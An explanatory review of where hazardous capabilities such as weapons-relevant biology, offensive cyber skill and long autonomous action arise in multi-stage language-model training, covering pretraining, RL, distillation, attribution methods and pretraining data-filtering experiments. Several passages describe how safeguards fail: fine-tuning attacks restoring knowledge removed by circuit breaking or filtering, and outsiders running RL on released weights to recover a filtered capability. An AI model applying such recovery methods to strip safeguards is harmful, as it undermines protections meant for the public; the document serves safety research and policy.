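# Where dangerous capabilities arise in multi-stage AI training

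## What stages does a frontier model pass through?

A frontier AI model is a large neural network, usually a language model, that is among the most capable in existence. Developers build one in several stages over weeks or months. They first train it to predict a very large amount of text, then train it on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets, and finally turn it into an assistant or an agent by showing it good answers and rewarding successful attempts. Every stage adjusts the same set of numbers, the model's weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

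Some finished models have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm if somebody misused them or if the model acted on them unasked. The three kinds relevant here are biological and chemical knowledge that bears on weapons, offensive cyber skill (finding and exploiting flaws in software), and long autonomous action, in which a model pursues a goal through many steps without supervision. Any stage of training, or several together, could have produced such an ability. Developers who want to keep an ability out of a model need to know which data or training to change, and regulators who want early warning need to know when to look.

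### Training on text

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The developer trains the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from text and code. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The developer doesn't specify which subjects to learn; the model picks up grammar, chemistry and programming because they all help it predict the text.

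Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, came from one of the few pipelines that outsiders can follow from end to end. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights. The pretraining mixture holds 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% are from web pages, nearly 14% from academic documents and 7% from code, with the rest mostly mathematical. Pretraining of the larger of the two models, which has 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), stopped after 5.5 trillion tokens. Using the common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, this stage took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the unit of training compute also used in legal thresholds.

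In mid-training, which some papers call annealing or continued pretraining, the developer continues next-token training on a smaller, curated mixture with a high share of data useful for later stages. Olmo 3's mixture came to 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the pretraining total. About a fifth was mathematics, mostly synthetic, and another fifth was code. About 14% was question-and-answer material, 8% was worked reasoning written by other models, and 6% was instructions with responses. The rest was high-quality web text and papers. Ettinger and colleagues explain that they saved valuable sources of a few billion tokens for this stage because such sources would have little effect among the trillions of tokens in pretraining.

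Other developers have made the stage much larger and shifted its data towards agents, meaning models that use software tools over many steps. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings et al., 2026) describes a 500-billion-token recipe from the chip maker NVIDIA. Most of the data is material that software engineering produces naturally, such as whole code repositories, proposed changes with their discussions, and build logs. A tenth consists of recorded agent sessions, which pretraining corpora almost entirely lack. The paper also cites the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open model, who reported about 1.55 trillion tokens of mid-training, some fifteen times Olmo 3's figure.

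Long-context extension lets the model use much longer inputs. Training on long sequences takes a lot of compute, so most developers pretrain on short ones and lengthen them later, using long documents and adjusting how the model encodes each token's position. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 went from 8,192 tokens of context to 65,536 in a stage of 100 billion tokens. About a third of those tokens came from long documents and the rest from the mid-training mixture, which protects performance on short inputs. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that this stage uses between 20 billion and 800 billion tokens.

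The order of the stages also varies. According to Ettinger and colleagues, context extension came before mid-training for the Llama 3.1 models, after it for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and only after supervised fine-tuning for GLM 4.5. A claim about what mid-training does may therefore refer to different points in training for different models. All this next-token training produces the base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

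### Post-training

Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer shows the model prompts with good responses and trains it to reproduce the responses token by token. This uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but normally only on the response. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, contained about 2.25 million such examples, most of them with long written-out reasoning.

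Preference training comes next in the Olmo pipeline. Each example pairs a better response to a prompt with a worse one, and the method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. The team used 200,000 pairs, taking the better response from a strong model and the worse one from a much weaker model of the same family, so that the two differed in quality of reasoning. At this stage, training directly on the strong model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but training on the contrast between the two responses still helped.

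Reinforcement learning (RL) does away with the response to copy. The model makes its own attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. For Olmo 3 a program compared mathematical answers with a reference, code ran against test cases, and another language model graded open conversation. The algorithm, a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at one prompt and gives attempt *i* the advantage

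A*ᵢ* = r*ᵢ* − mean(r₁, …, r_G),

where r is the reward and G the number of attempts. Suppose two attempts out of eight succeed and each success earns 1. The mean is 0.25, so the two successes receive +0.75 and the six failures −0.25, and the update pushes probability from one to the other. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. RL of this kind depends on the model already succeeding now and then.

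The stages of training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took very different amounts of machine time. Each GPU-day figure below is the number of days multiplied by the number of GPUs, both of which Ettinger and colleagues report.

| Stage | Data | Training signal | Approximate GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | Next token | 40,700 |
| Mid-training | Two runs of 100 billion tokens | Next token | 1,500 |
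| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | Next token | 1,000 |
| SFT | 2.25 million examples | Next token of a given response | 1,500, for four trial runs |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | Better response over worse | 50 per trial run |
| RL, first release | About 105,000 prompts | Reward | 1,100 |
| RL, extended | Same prompts | Reward | 4,700 more |

Small stages can change scores considerably. On the team's composite of mathematics tests, the base model scored 48.4 after pretraining and 69.7 after mid-training, then fell to 61.4 after the context extension. The team used a different, harder set of tests for post-training. On the 2025 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model scored 66.2 after SFT, 70.7 after preference training and 72.5 after RL.

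After the first release, the team continued its best RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, taking it from 750 steps to 2,300 (last two rows of the table). If the run's first five days also used 224 GPUs, the extension raised RL's machine time from about 3% of pretraining's to about 14%. The AIME score rose to 78.1, and performance was still improving when the team ran out of compute and stopped.

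One mid-sized model can't establish an industry trend. GPU-days also overstate RL's share of compute, because most of the machines are generating attempts and the ones that update the weights spent 75% of their time waiting for data. Still, the direction agrees with some of the theory. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a scaling law to small models and finds that the best share of compute for RL grows with scale, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. In the simplified mathematical setting of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), however, pretraining always keeps the largest share, and the best share for RL first rises with the total budget and then falls. Neither paper measures what the leading laboratories actually spend, and developers rarely publish a breakdown as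 detailed as Olmo 3's.

### Branching, merging and reuse

Olmo 3's training stages run almost in a single line, with some branching and merging. The team ran mid-training twice on the 32-billion-parameter model with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. It merged checkpoints again after the context extension and after SFT. Training branches much more in frontier models.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's technical report on its open-weight flagship, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb, counting only active parameters, gives nearly 10²⁵ FLOP, about nine times the figure for Olmo 3. The company judged that the model trailed the best closed models by three to six months on reasoning.

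After pretraining, the path divides. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each of several domains, among them mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, and each specialist went through its own SFT and its own RL. The company then trained one unified model to take on the abilities of all of them by distillation, which means training a student model on the outputs or probabilities of a teacher. In the on-policy form that DeepSeek used, the student writes its own response to a prompt. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities π_S with the teacher's π_T and reduces the reverse KL divergence,

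Σ π_S log(π_S / π_T),

summed over the possible next tokens. The student pays a heavy price for favouring a token that the teacher thinks unlikely. Where ordinary RL gives one score at the end of an attempt, this gives guidance at every word.

Other open developers had adopted much the same design by the summer of 2026. *Motif 3* (2026) reports seven specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports twelve. The Motif team turned off task grading during the merger, so the student received no reward at that step. What the specialists had learned from reward reached the student through their probabilities. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports an industrial test with six strongly diverged specialists, in which the student recovered 97% of their average gain, compared with 42% for the best weight-merging method. This transfer makes a capability's origin harder to trace, because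 a developer could truthfully say that the released model had never been trained with RL on a certain kind of task, even if one of its teachers had been trained on little else.

Models are also trained on the outputs of other companies' models. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a base model that NVIDIA had already used for another release. Their SFT data included mathematical solutions generated by two DeepSeek models and an open OpenAI model. They then applied RL one domain at a time, and whenever training on a later domain damaged an earlier skill, they distilled the skill back in from the best of their own intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 is open, but it was trained on reasoning generated by Qwen, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, whose training data is not public. A model's lineage is the full set of runs, checkpoints, teachers and generated data from which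 it descends.

### Ability, willingness and repeated attempts

A capability is different from the tendency to use it. A model may be able to attack a computer system but decline to, or it may attack one without being asked. Safeguards also affect what a released product does. Some are refusals trained into the model, and others are external filters on requests and answers. If a tester gets nothing harmful from the released product, this shows only that the product did not help on that occasion. The underlying model may or may not have been able to.

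Post-training changes both what a model can do and what it is willing to do. About 86,000 of Olmo 3's SFT prompts are safety prompts, and two of Solar Open 2's twelve specialists are for safety and for abstention. During Olmo 3's extra three weeks of RL, its score on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 85.4 to 86.4. If the safety gain reflects more refusals, as it usually does on such tests, a tester who counted refusals as failures would have concluded that the model was losing ability while its mathematics was improving.

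Testing the base model avoids refusals, but base models often fail tasks because they lack practice at following instructions. Singhal and colleagues tried several measures on base models and found that none reliably predicted how well the model would do after fine-tuning. A latent capability is an ability that appears only rarely, or only after better prompting or slight further training, so a single attempt at each task will usually miss it.

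Hence the habit of giving a model many attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task once in 100 attempts, its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@128, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. Training that raised pass@1 to 10% would push pass@128 to practically 100%, although the model could already solve the task. This is why Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, count a gain as new ability only if pass@128 rises, and treat a rise in pass@1 alone as a sharpening of existing ability.

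Two benchmarks with the same average pass@1 can have different pass@128. If a model solves each task on one benchmark in 1% of attempts, and on another always solves one task in a hundred and never the others, its pass@1 is 1% on both. Its pass@128 is 72% on the first and 1% on the second.

How much a rare success matters also depends on the hazard. If a computer can check the result immediately, as it often can with a software exploit, an attacker can try 128 times and keep the attempt that works. Someone without expertise who asks for scientific advice 128 times has no easy way to tell which answer is right. Long autonomous tasks depend mostly on reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time.

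## What does it mean to say that a stage introduced a capability?

If a model fails a test before reinforcement learning (RL) and passes it afterwards, the claim that RL introduced the ability can mean three different things.

The stage may have supplied information that the model lacked. A model that has never encountered the date of an obscure treaty can only guess it, however often it is asked. For reasoning tasks, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that a mathematical problem already determines its answer, so in the strict information-theoretic sense the model lacks no information once it has the question. It may still lack a procedure for finding the answer, and training that provides one also counts as supplying something new.

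Alternatively, the stage may have made a latent capability reliable. Zhang, Neubig and Yue saw this when they ran RL on problems no harder than those in pretraining. Pass@1 rose, but pass@128 did not change.

The stage may instead have only revealed a capability that the model already had but that testers' prompts had failed to elicit. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) forced Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model, to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 49.4% to 64.4% with no change to its weights. The same sentence cut a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the Qwen model's score by 19.4 points.

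These cases call for different responses. If the pretraining corpus supplied the information, a developer can try removing it. If RL made a rare success reliable, the base model was already hazardous in the hands of anyone able to train it further. If a stage only made the ability visible, the risk already existed and the earlier test was wrong. A single stage can also do all three.

### Methods of attribution

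The most direct method is to remove or change a stage, retrain, and compare the results. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines a stage's effect this way, as the model's performance minus the performance it would have had without that stage's updates. The comparison requires retraining because the model without those updates doesn't already exist.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue pretrained models on different data mixes and then gave each model the same RL, which was practical because the models had only 100 million parameters. They used arithmetic word problems set in two kinds of story. The pretraining mixes contained different amounts of the second kind, always as two-operation problems, the simplest form, while RL covered both kinds. When the second kind made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to extend the skill to it. At 1%, RL succeeded, even on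 problems with 20 operations. This is good causal evidence about small models and synthetic problems, but repeating the pretraining of a frontier model would cost far more than most experiments could justify.

The experimenter also has to decide what should replace the removed stage, because dropping it removes its data, compute and position in the sequence together. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of data from that of timing by inserting the same 500 million tokens either over the last 9% of base training or in the final 1%. Inserting them in the final 1% changed the base model's behaviour most. The study measured misaligned tendencies, though, and capabilities may respond differently.

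Zhang, Du and colleagues also offer a method that avoids retraining. It records the training run and estimates, to a first approximation, how each update's effect carries through all the later ones. On a small language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, the estimates had correlations of 0.86 to 0.98 with the results of actual retraining, depending on the stage. On an image task, the correlations were 0.55 to 0.84. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of remaining training steps, so the method is least dependable for pretraining.

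It is much cheaper to compare checkpoints by testing the model before and after each stage and looking for a jump in the score. This shows when the ability appeared in tests, but it can be badly misleading about what produced it. Mao and colleagues took checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, and gave them all the same RL, with correct rewards, on freshly generated arithmetic problems. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, RL added 0.4 points on average. By the end of pretraining, at 3.9 trillion tokens, the model still scored only 2.5% before RL, but RL added 79.5 points. Comparing scores before and after RL would suggest that pretraining contributed almost nothing, although the same RL had achieved very little on the early checkpoint. In another pair of checkpoints, both scored 3.5% before RL, but in their best runs RL raised one to 8.5% and the other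 to 55%.

Measuring the base model's pass@128 guards against part of this error. If the base model solves a task with a hard-to-guess answer even once, RL did not create the ability from nothing. Finding no successes is weaker evidence that the ability was missing. A model with a 2.3% success rate would still fail all 128 independent attempts about 5% of the time, and a base model may fail simply because the prompt doesn't suit it.

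### Tracing outputs to documents

Influence functions connect an output to individual training documents. They estimate how the probability of a given answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the document, which determines the direction in which training on the document moves the weights, and ∇f is the gradient of the answer's log-probability. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and multiplying by its inverse converts the document's gradient into the eventual shift in the weights. Nobody can compute H exactly for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it.

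Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared there, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents. A document that helped with one mathematical question tended to help with others of the same type, and many of the most influential documents demonstrated the procedure in formulas or code.

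If hazardous subjects follow the same pattern, a developer could find and delete a dangerous fact more easily than the scattered material that teaches a model to reason about it. (Data-filtering experiments test this more directly.) But the calculation has large gaps. Ruis and colleagues ranked only a sample of the corpus, because ranking all of it for a single question would take about as much compute as pretraining. They considered only some of the models' weights. They also scored no documents from the fine-tuning that followed pretraining, so they could not have detected that stage's contribution even if it made one.

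Other work fills some of these gaps. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (2020) had already extended influence functions to trace a fine-tuned model's behaviour back to its pretraining data, and its scores agreed well with the actual effect of removing examples. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that training models first on abstract data generated by simple algorithms improved their later pretraining on text, code and mathematics, which supports the view that procedures can be learned apart from facts.

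### A worked example

The OLMo 2 result shows two stages depending on each other. A hypothetical example with round numbers illustrates the consequences. A developer trains four versions of a model, one for each combination of filtered or unfiltered corpus and RL or no RL, and measures how often each version succeeds at a hazardous task.

| | No RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered corpus | 2% | 6% |
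| Full corpus | 10% | 50% |

RL adds 40 points if the model was trained on the full corpus and 4 if it was trained on the filtered one. The documents that the filter removed add 44 points with RL and 8 without it.

We can force a single answer with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint gain by averaging what each contributor adds across every possible order. If the corpus comes first, it adds 8 points and RL then adds 40. If RL comes first, it adds 4 points and the corpus then adds 44. RL can't actually precede pretraining, so "RL first" here means applying RL to the filtered model. The averages are 26 points for the corpus and 22 for RL, which add up to the full 48-point rise from 2% to 50%.

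These averages don't show how the gain came about. The corpus alone adds 8 points and RL alone adds 4. The other 36 points (50 − 10 − 6 + 2) are an interaction effect that appears only when both are present. The Shapley value assigns half of these points to each contributor, but this equal split is a convention for sharing credit and not a measured property of the model.

Even the size of the interaction depends on the measure. In ratios, the corpus alone multiplies the success rate by five and RL alone multiplies it by three. Together these would predict a 30% success rate, leaving only 20 points for the interaction to explain. If an attacker can make 128 independent attempts and all the tasks are equally hard, neither stage matters much, because the filtered model without RL already succeeds about 92% of the time and the other three models almost always succeed.

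The question of which stage introduced a capability may have no single answer, but the effect of removing one stage is well defined if the rest of the pipeline stays fixed. Dropping RL lowers the model's score from 50% to 10%, and filtering the corpus instead lowers it from 50% to 6%. These losses of 40 and 44 points add up to more than the model's whole score. A method that simply adds up the effects of separate stages, as the estimates of Zhang, Du and colleagues do, cannot represent this.

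However, the developer may not control the rest of the pipeline. If it skips RL but publishes the weights trained on the full corpus, an outsider can run the RL and reach 50%. If it filters the corpus instead, the outsider's RL run reaches only 6%, unless the outsider also has the missing documents and trains on them.

### Spurious rewards

A real gain from an RL stage may not come from the information in the reward. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with progressively worse rewards and measured the change on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding selected wrong answers added 24.1, and rewarding any response with something in an answer box added 13.8. Assigning rewards by coin toss added 21.4. Like a placebo in a drug trial, the coin-toss run kept everything in normal RL except information about which answers were right, and it still produced nearly three-quarters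 of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

Shao and colleagues attributed this to training amplifying a habit from pretraining. Before RL, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of the answers with code right, compared with 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 95%. Llama and OLMo 2 models had no such useful habit, and their performance mostly stayed flat or got worse when they were trained with spurious rewards.

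Rewarding responses by coin toss shouldn't favour any habit, because on average it pushes every response up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attributed the bias to clipping, a part of the GRPO algorithm that stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far, typically by 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, but rarer tokens can. The model therefore drifts towards what it already tends to write. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes this explanation. In its runs on the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and scores often improved with clipping switched off.

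Another challenge is that the Qwen model had very probably been trained on the benchmark's problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen's figure fell to zero. On randomly generated arithmetic, only accurate rewards gave steady gains. They also found that the official chat format had lowered the model's starting score, so part of the apparent gain was recovery from a bad prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that several RL papers, including this one, understate starting scores.

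Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They found a group of middle layers that seemed to trigger the retrieval of memorised answers, and they could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling particular neurons there. On a benchmark free of leaked problems, the gains were small, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers suggest that better formatting or latent skill explains these gains.

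Contamination may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues found that random rewards also helped a stronger Llama model distilled from a reasoning model, while a smaller Qwen model that had probably seen the same leaked problems gained much less. They conclude that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. However, their Llama result could also reflect contamination, because by their own account both the model's base and its teacher showed contamination on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues revised their abstract in February 2026 to say that large gains from random rewards can occur without any real improvement in capability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards in RL, leaves open whether clipping, contamination or model strength explains the gains. In all three explanations, the gain depends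 on something the model had before RL.

The newest evidence favours latent skill in at least some cases. Mao and colleagues used newly generated problems, so the model could not have memorised the answers. On a checkpoint from early in mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points, though four of the eight runs produced most of that gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. They also tried replacing the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs went from 20.5% to 68.5%; without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Picking the best run by its test score uses the correct answers, so the averages are a safer guide. Still, neither the random tokens nor the random rewards could have taught the model arithmetic. Mao and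 colleagues acknowledge that the model may have gained no new knowledge and only learned to produce correct answers more consistently.

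## Does hazardous scientific knowledge come from the pretraining corpus?

To test whether models need particular documents to acquire scientific knowledge, several teams have removed those documents from the training data and retrained the models, a method known as data filtering. In most of these experiments, language models of up to about 7 billion parameters lacked most of the relevant factual knowledge when trained without the documents. It is much less certain whether the same holds for frontier models.

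### Removing hazardous biology from a 7-billion-parameter model

The fullest experiment comes from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and used another 50 billion for mid-training, or annealing. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training each model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the figure for Olmo 3.

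The filter has two steps. The first is a simple text search for key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 papers on biology that could bear on weapons. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the corpus without further checks. In the second step, a small classifier reads each remaining document and judges whether it is about the target subject or just ordinary biology. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

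The team trained one model with a strong filter that removed every document the term list caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. A second model had the same pretraining filter, but its annealing filter used the classifier to keep some of the documents the term list caught, so it removed only 4.96% of annealing documents. The team repeated a little of the remaining data so that the filtered models trained on 550 billion tokens, as many as the unfiltered one, so a shorter training run can't explain the results. But because the team filtered both stages, the experiment doesn't show which stage gave the unfiltered model its knowledge of biology.

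To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark that tests fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The unfiltered model scored about 50%, which is weak evidence of knowledge because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore made two stricter versions. One removes questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and, instead of showing the options together, compares the probability the model assigns to each answer on its own, corrected for length.

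The filtered models scored clearly worse than the unfiltered model on the first version, though still above chance, and no better than chance on the second. They showed no apparent loss on common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension, school and college biology, or the 53 non-biological subjects in MMLU.

A low score could still mean that the knowledge was there but hidden. To check this, the team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen topics, by training both kinds of model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge, which Wikipedia articles on unrelated subjects could hardly have taught them. The filtered models' scores didn't change. This is good evidence that the knowledge was still in the circuit-broken models' weights, and that filtering had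 prevented models from acquiring it.

The harder attack was to train the models further on the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the same 24,453 papers. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Because the attack supplies the missing text, any recovery would be the model learning the subject. The result is therefore better evidence of how much training it takes to put knowledge back than of where the knowledge came from. That amount is still small, since 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of what the model saw in training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, and point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

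The filtered models could also still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They had lost particular facts but could still answer from a technical passage, so a filtered model with a search tool might find much of what the filter removed. As the team notes, a person could use the same search tool directly, which limits how much help the model adds. That point is less reassuring when the model is an agent that can search, read and compare sources itself.

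The filter's key terms also came from the papers that accompany WMDP, the benchmark used in the test. The experiment shows that a filter can remove a subject that has been described well with 24,453 examples, but not that the same filter would catch a hazard nobody had thought to describe.

Filtering has worked less well against behaviour. Other researchers who removed toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply don't depend on any particular fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

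### Filtering individual tokens

If a web page about farming contains one paragraph on a disease, a document filter can only keep or remove the whole page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried removing only the relevant words. Their models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in, trying to make the models bad at medicine while keeping them good at biology.

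A classifier marked each token in the corpus as medical or not. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stay in the input, but training ignores the model's predictions of them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. Both versions keep the rest of the document. Across filters that removed between 3% and 50% of the corpus, for the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

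Their best-known result is a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. They took the filtered model's loss on medical articles and worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model ÷ compute for an unfiltered model with equal medical loss.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, replacing medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The model trained with token replacement had therefore learned about as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute. Somebody would not necessarily need 7,000 times the compute to teach it medicine, because they could train it on medical text.

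The 7,000-fold figure is also less exact than it looks. Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of data suited to its size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count, and their largest model would have used about 900 times the compute of their smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore seems to put the matching unfiltered model well below the smallest one they trained, where the curve is extrapolated.

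This kind of filtering also manipulates loss itself, so the largest models were given ordinary tests as well. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not do noticeably worse on subjects outside biology and medicine. The token-filtered models also did slightly worse in biology. Another model judged that they answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one of their answers began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

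Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A more aggressive threshold could compensate, but with some harm to everything else the model learned. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a document filter that removed over 8% of the training data, a similar share to the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Its recall was 98% and its precision was 44%, so it caught nearly all the target documents, but more than half of what it removed was something else.

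The effect of filtering grew with model size, whether the filter removed tokens or whole documents. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They used subjects closer to the hazards, namely virology, nuclear physics and cybersecurity, and added the programming language Lisp as a harmless fourth. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. In their 800-million-parameter experiments, removing a subject made a measurable difference even though each one made up only about 40 million tokens, or a quarter of one per cent of the 16 billion tokens for everything else. For cybersecurity, though, they measured how well a model predicts research papers, which is not a direct measure of its ability to break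 into computers.

### What AI companies have tried

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar experiment at Anthropic. They scored every document in a pretraining corpus for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, with the same number of examples for each.

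Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The team describes this as a 33% reduction, because it counts only the part above the 25% that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, and the filter removed a third of that margin. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. The effect is real but much weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. The filter may have been narrower, or the model may have had too little hazardous knowledge for its removal to show. It is hard to tell which, because the post gives the model's size only as "medium".

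The classifier that did best on artificial test documents was a large Claude model with written instructions, but it was practical to use only as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained on data filtered with both classifiers did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects this happened because real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones. They settled on the smaller classifier alone, which they had trained on labelled examples.

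Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons, according to a public statement by one of its safeguards staff. Removing only directly relevant information had a relatively small effect, and broader filtering gave mixed results. Filtering even more would probably have removed so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. The employee also expected filtering to become less effective as models did more of their own research. This is the most direct comment any developer has made on the question, but it didn't include model sizes, test scores or a description of the filters, so readers can't tell whether the filters failed to remove the knowledge or the models worked it out themselves.

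Other companies have disclosed even less. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the 2025 experiment, notes that some providers report filtering for safety, including OpenAI for its open-weight gpt-oss models, but that none describes its methods. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for specific harms for future work. So a model may still have seen hazardous science even if its developer filters the pretraining data.

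O'Brien, *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, now worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a while with open-weight models but won't keep working as models become more capable.

### Models of genomes and proteins

Some biological models train on genetic sequences instead of sentences. They have the same kind of objective as language models, predicting missing or upcoming letters of a sequence. Their developers can filter the training data by species, using taxonomic databases that already record which sequences are viral. These labels are much cleaner than any available for web text.

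Evo 2 is an open-weight genomic model with versions of 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters. Its training corpus holds more than 8.8 trillion nucleotides (the letters of DNA), according to *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026). The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, so that the model wouldn't help anyone design human pathogens. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts the Evo series among the few biological design tools with any safeguard of this kind.

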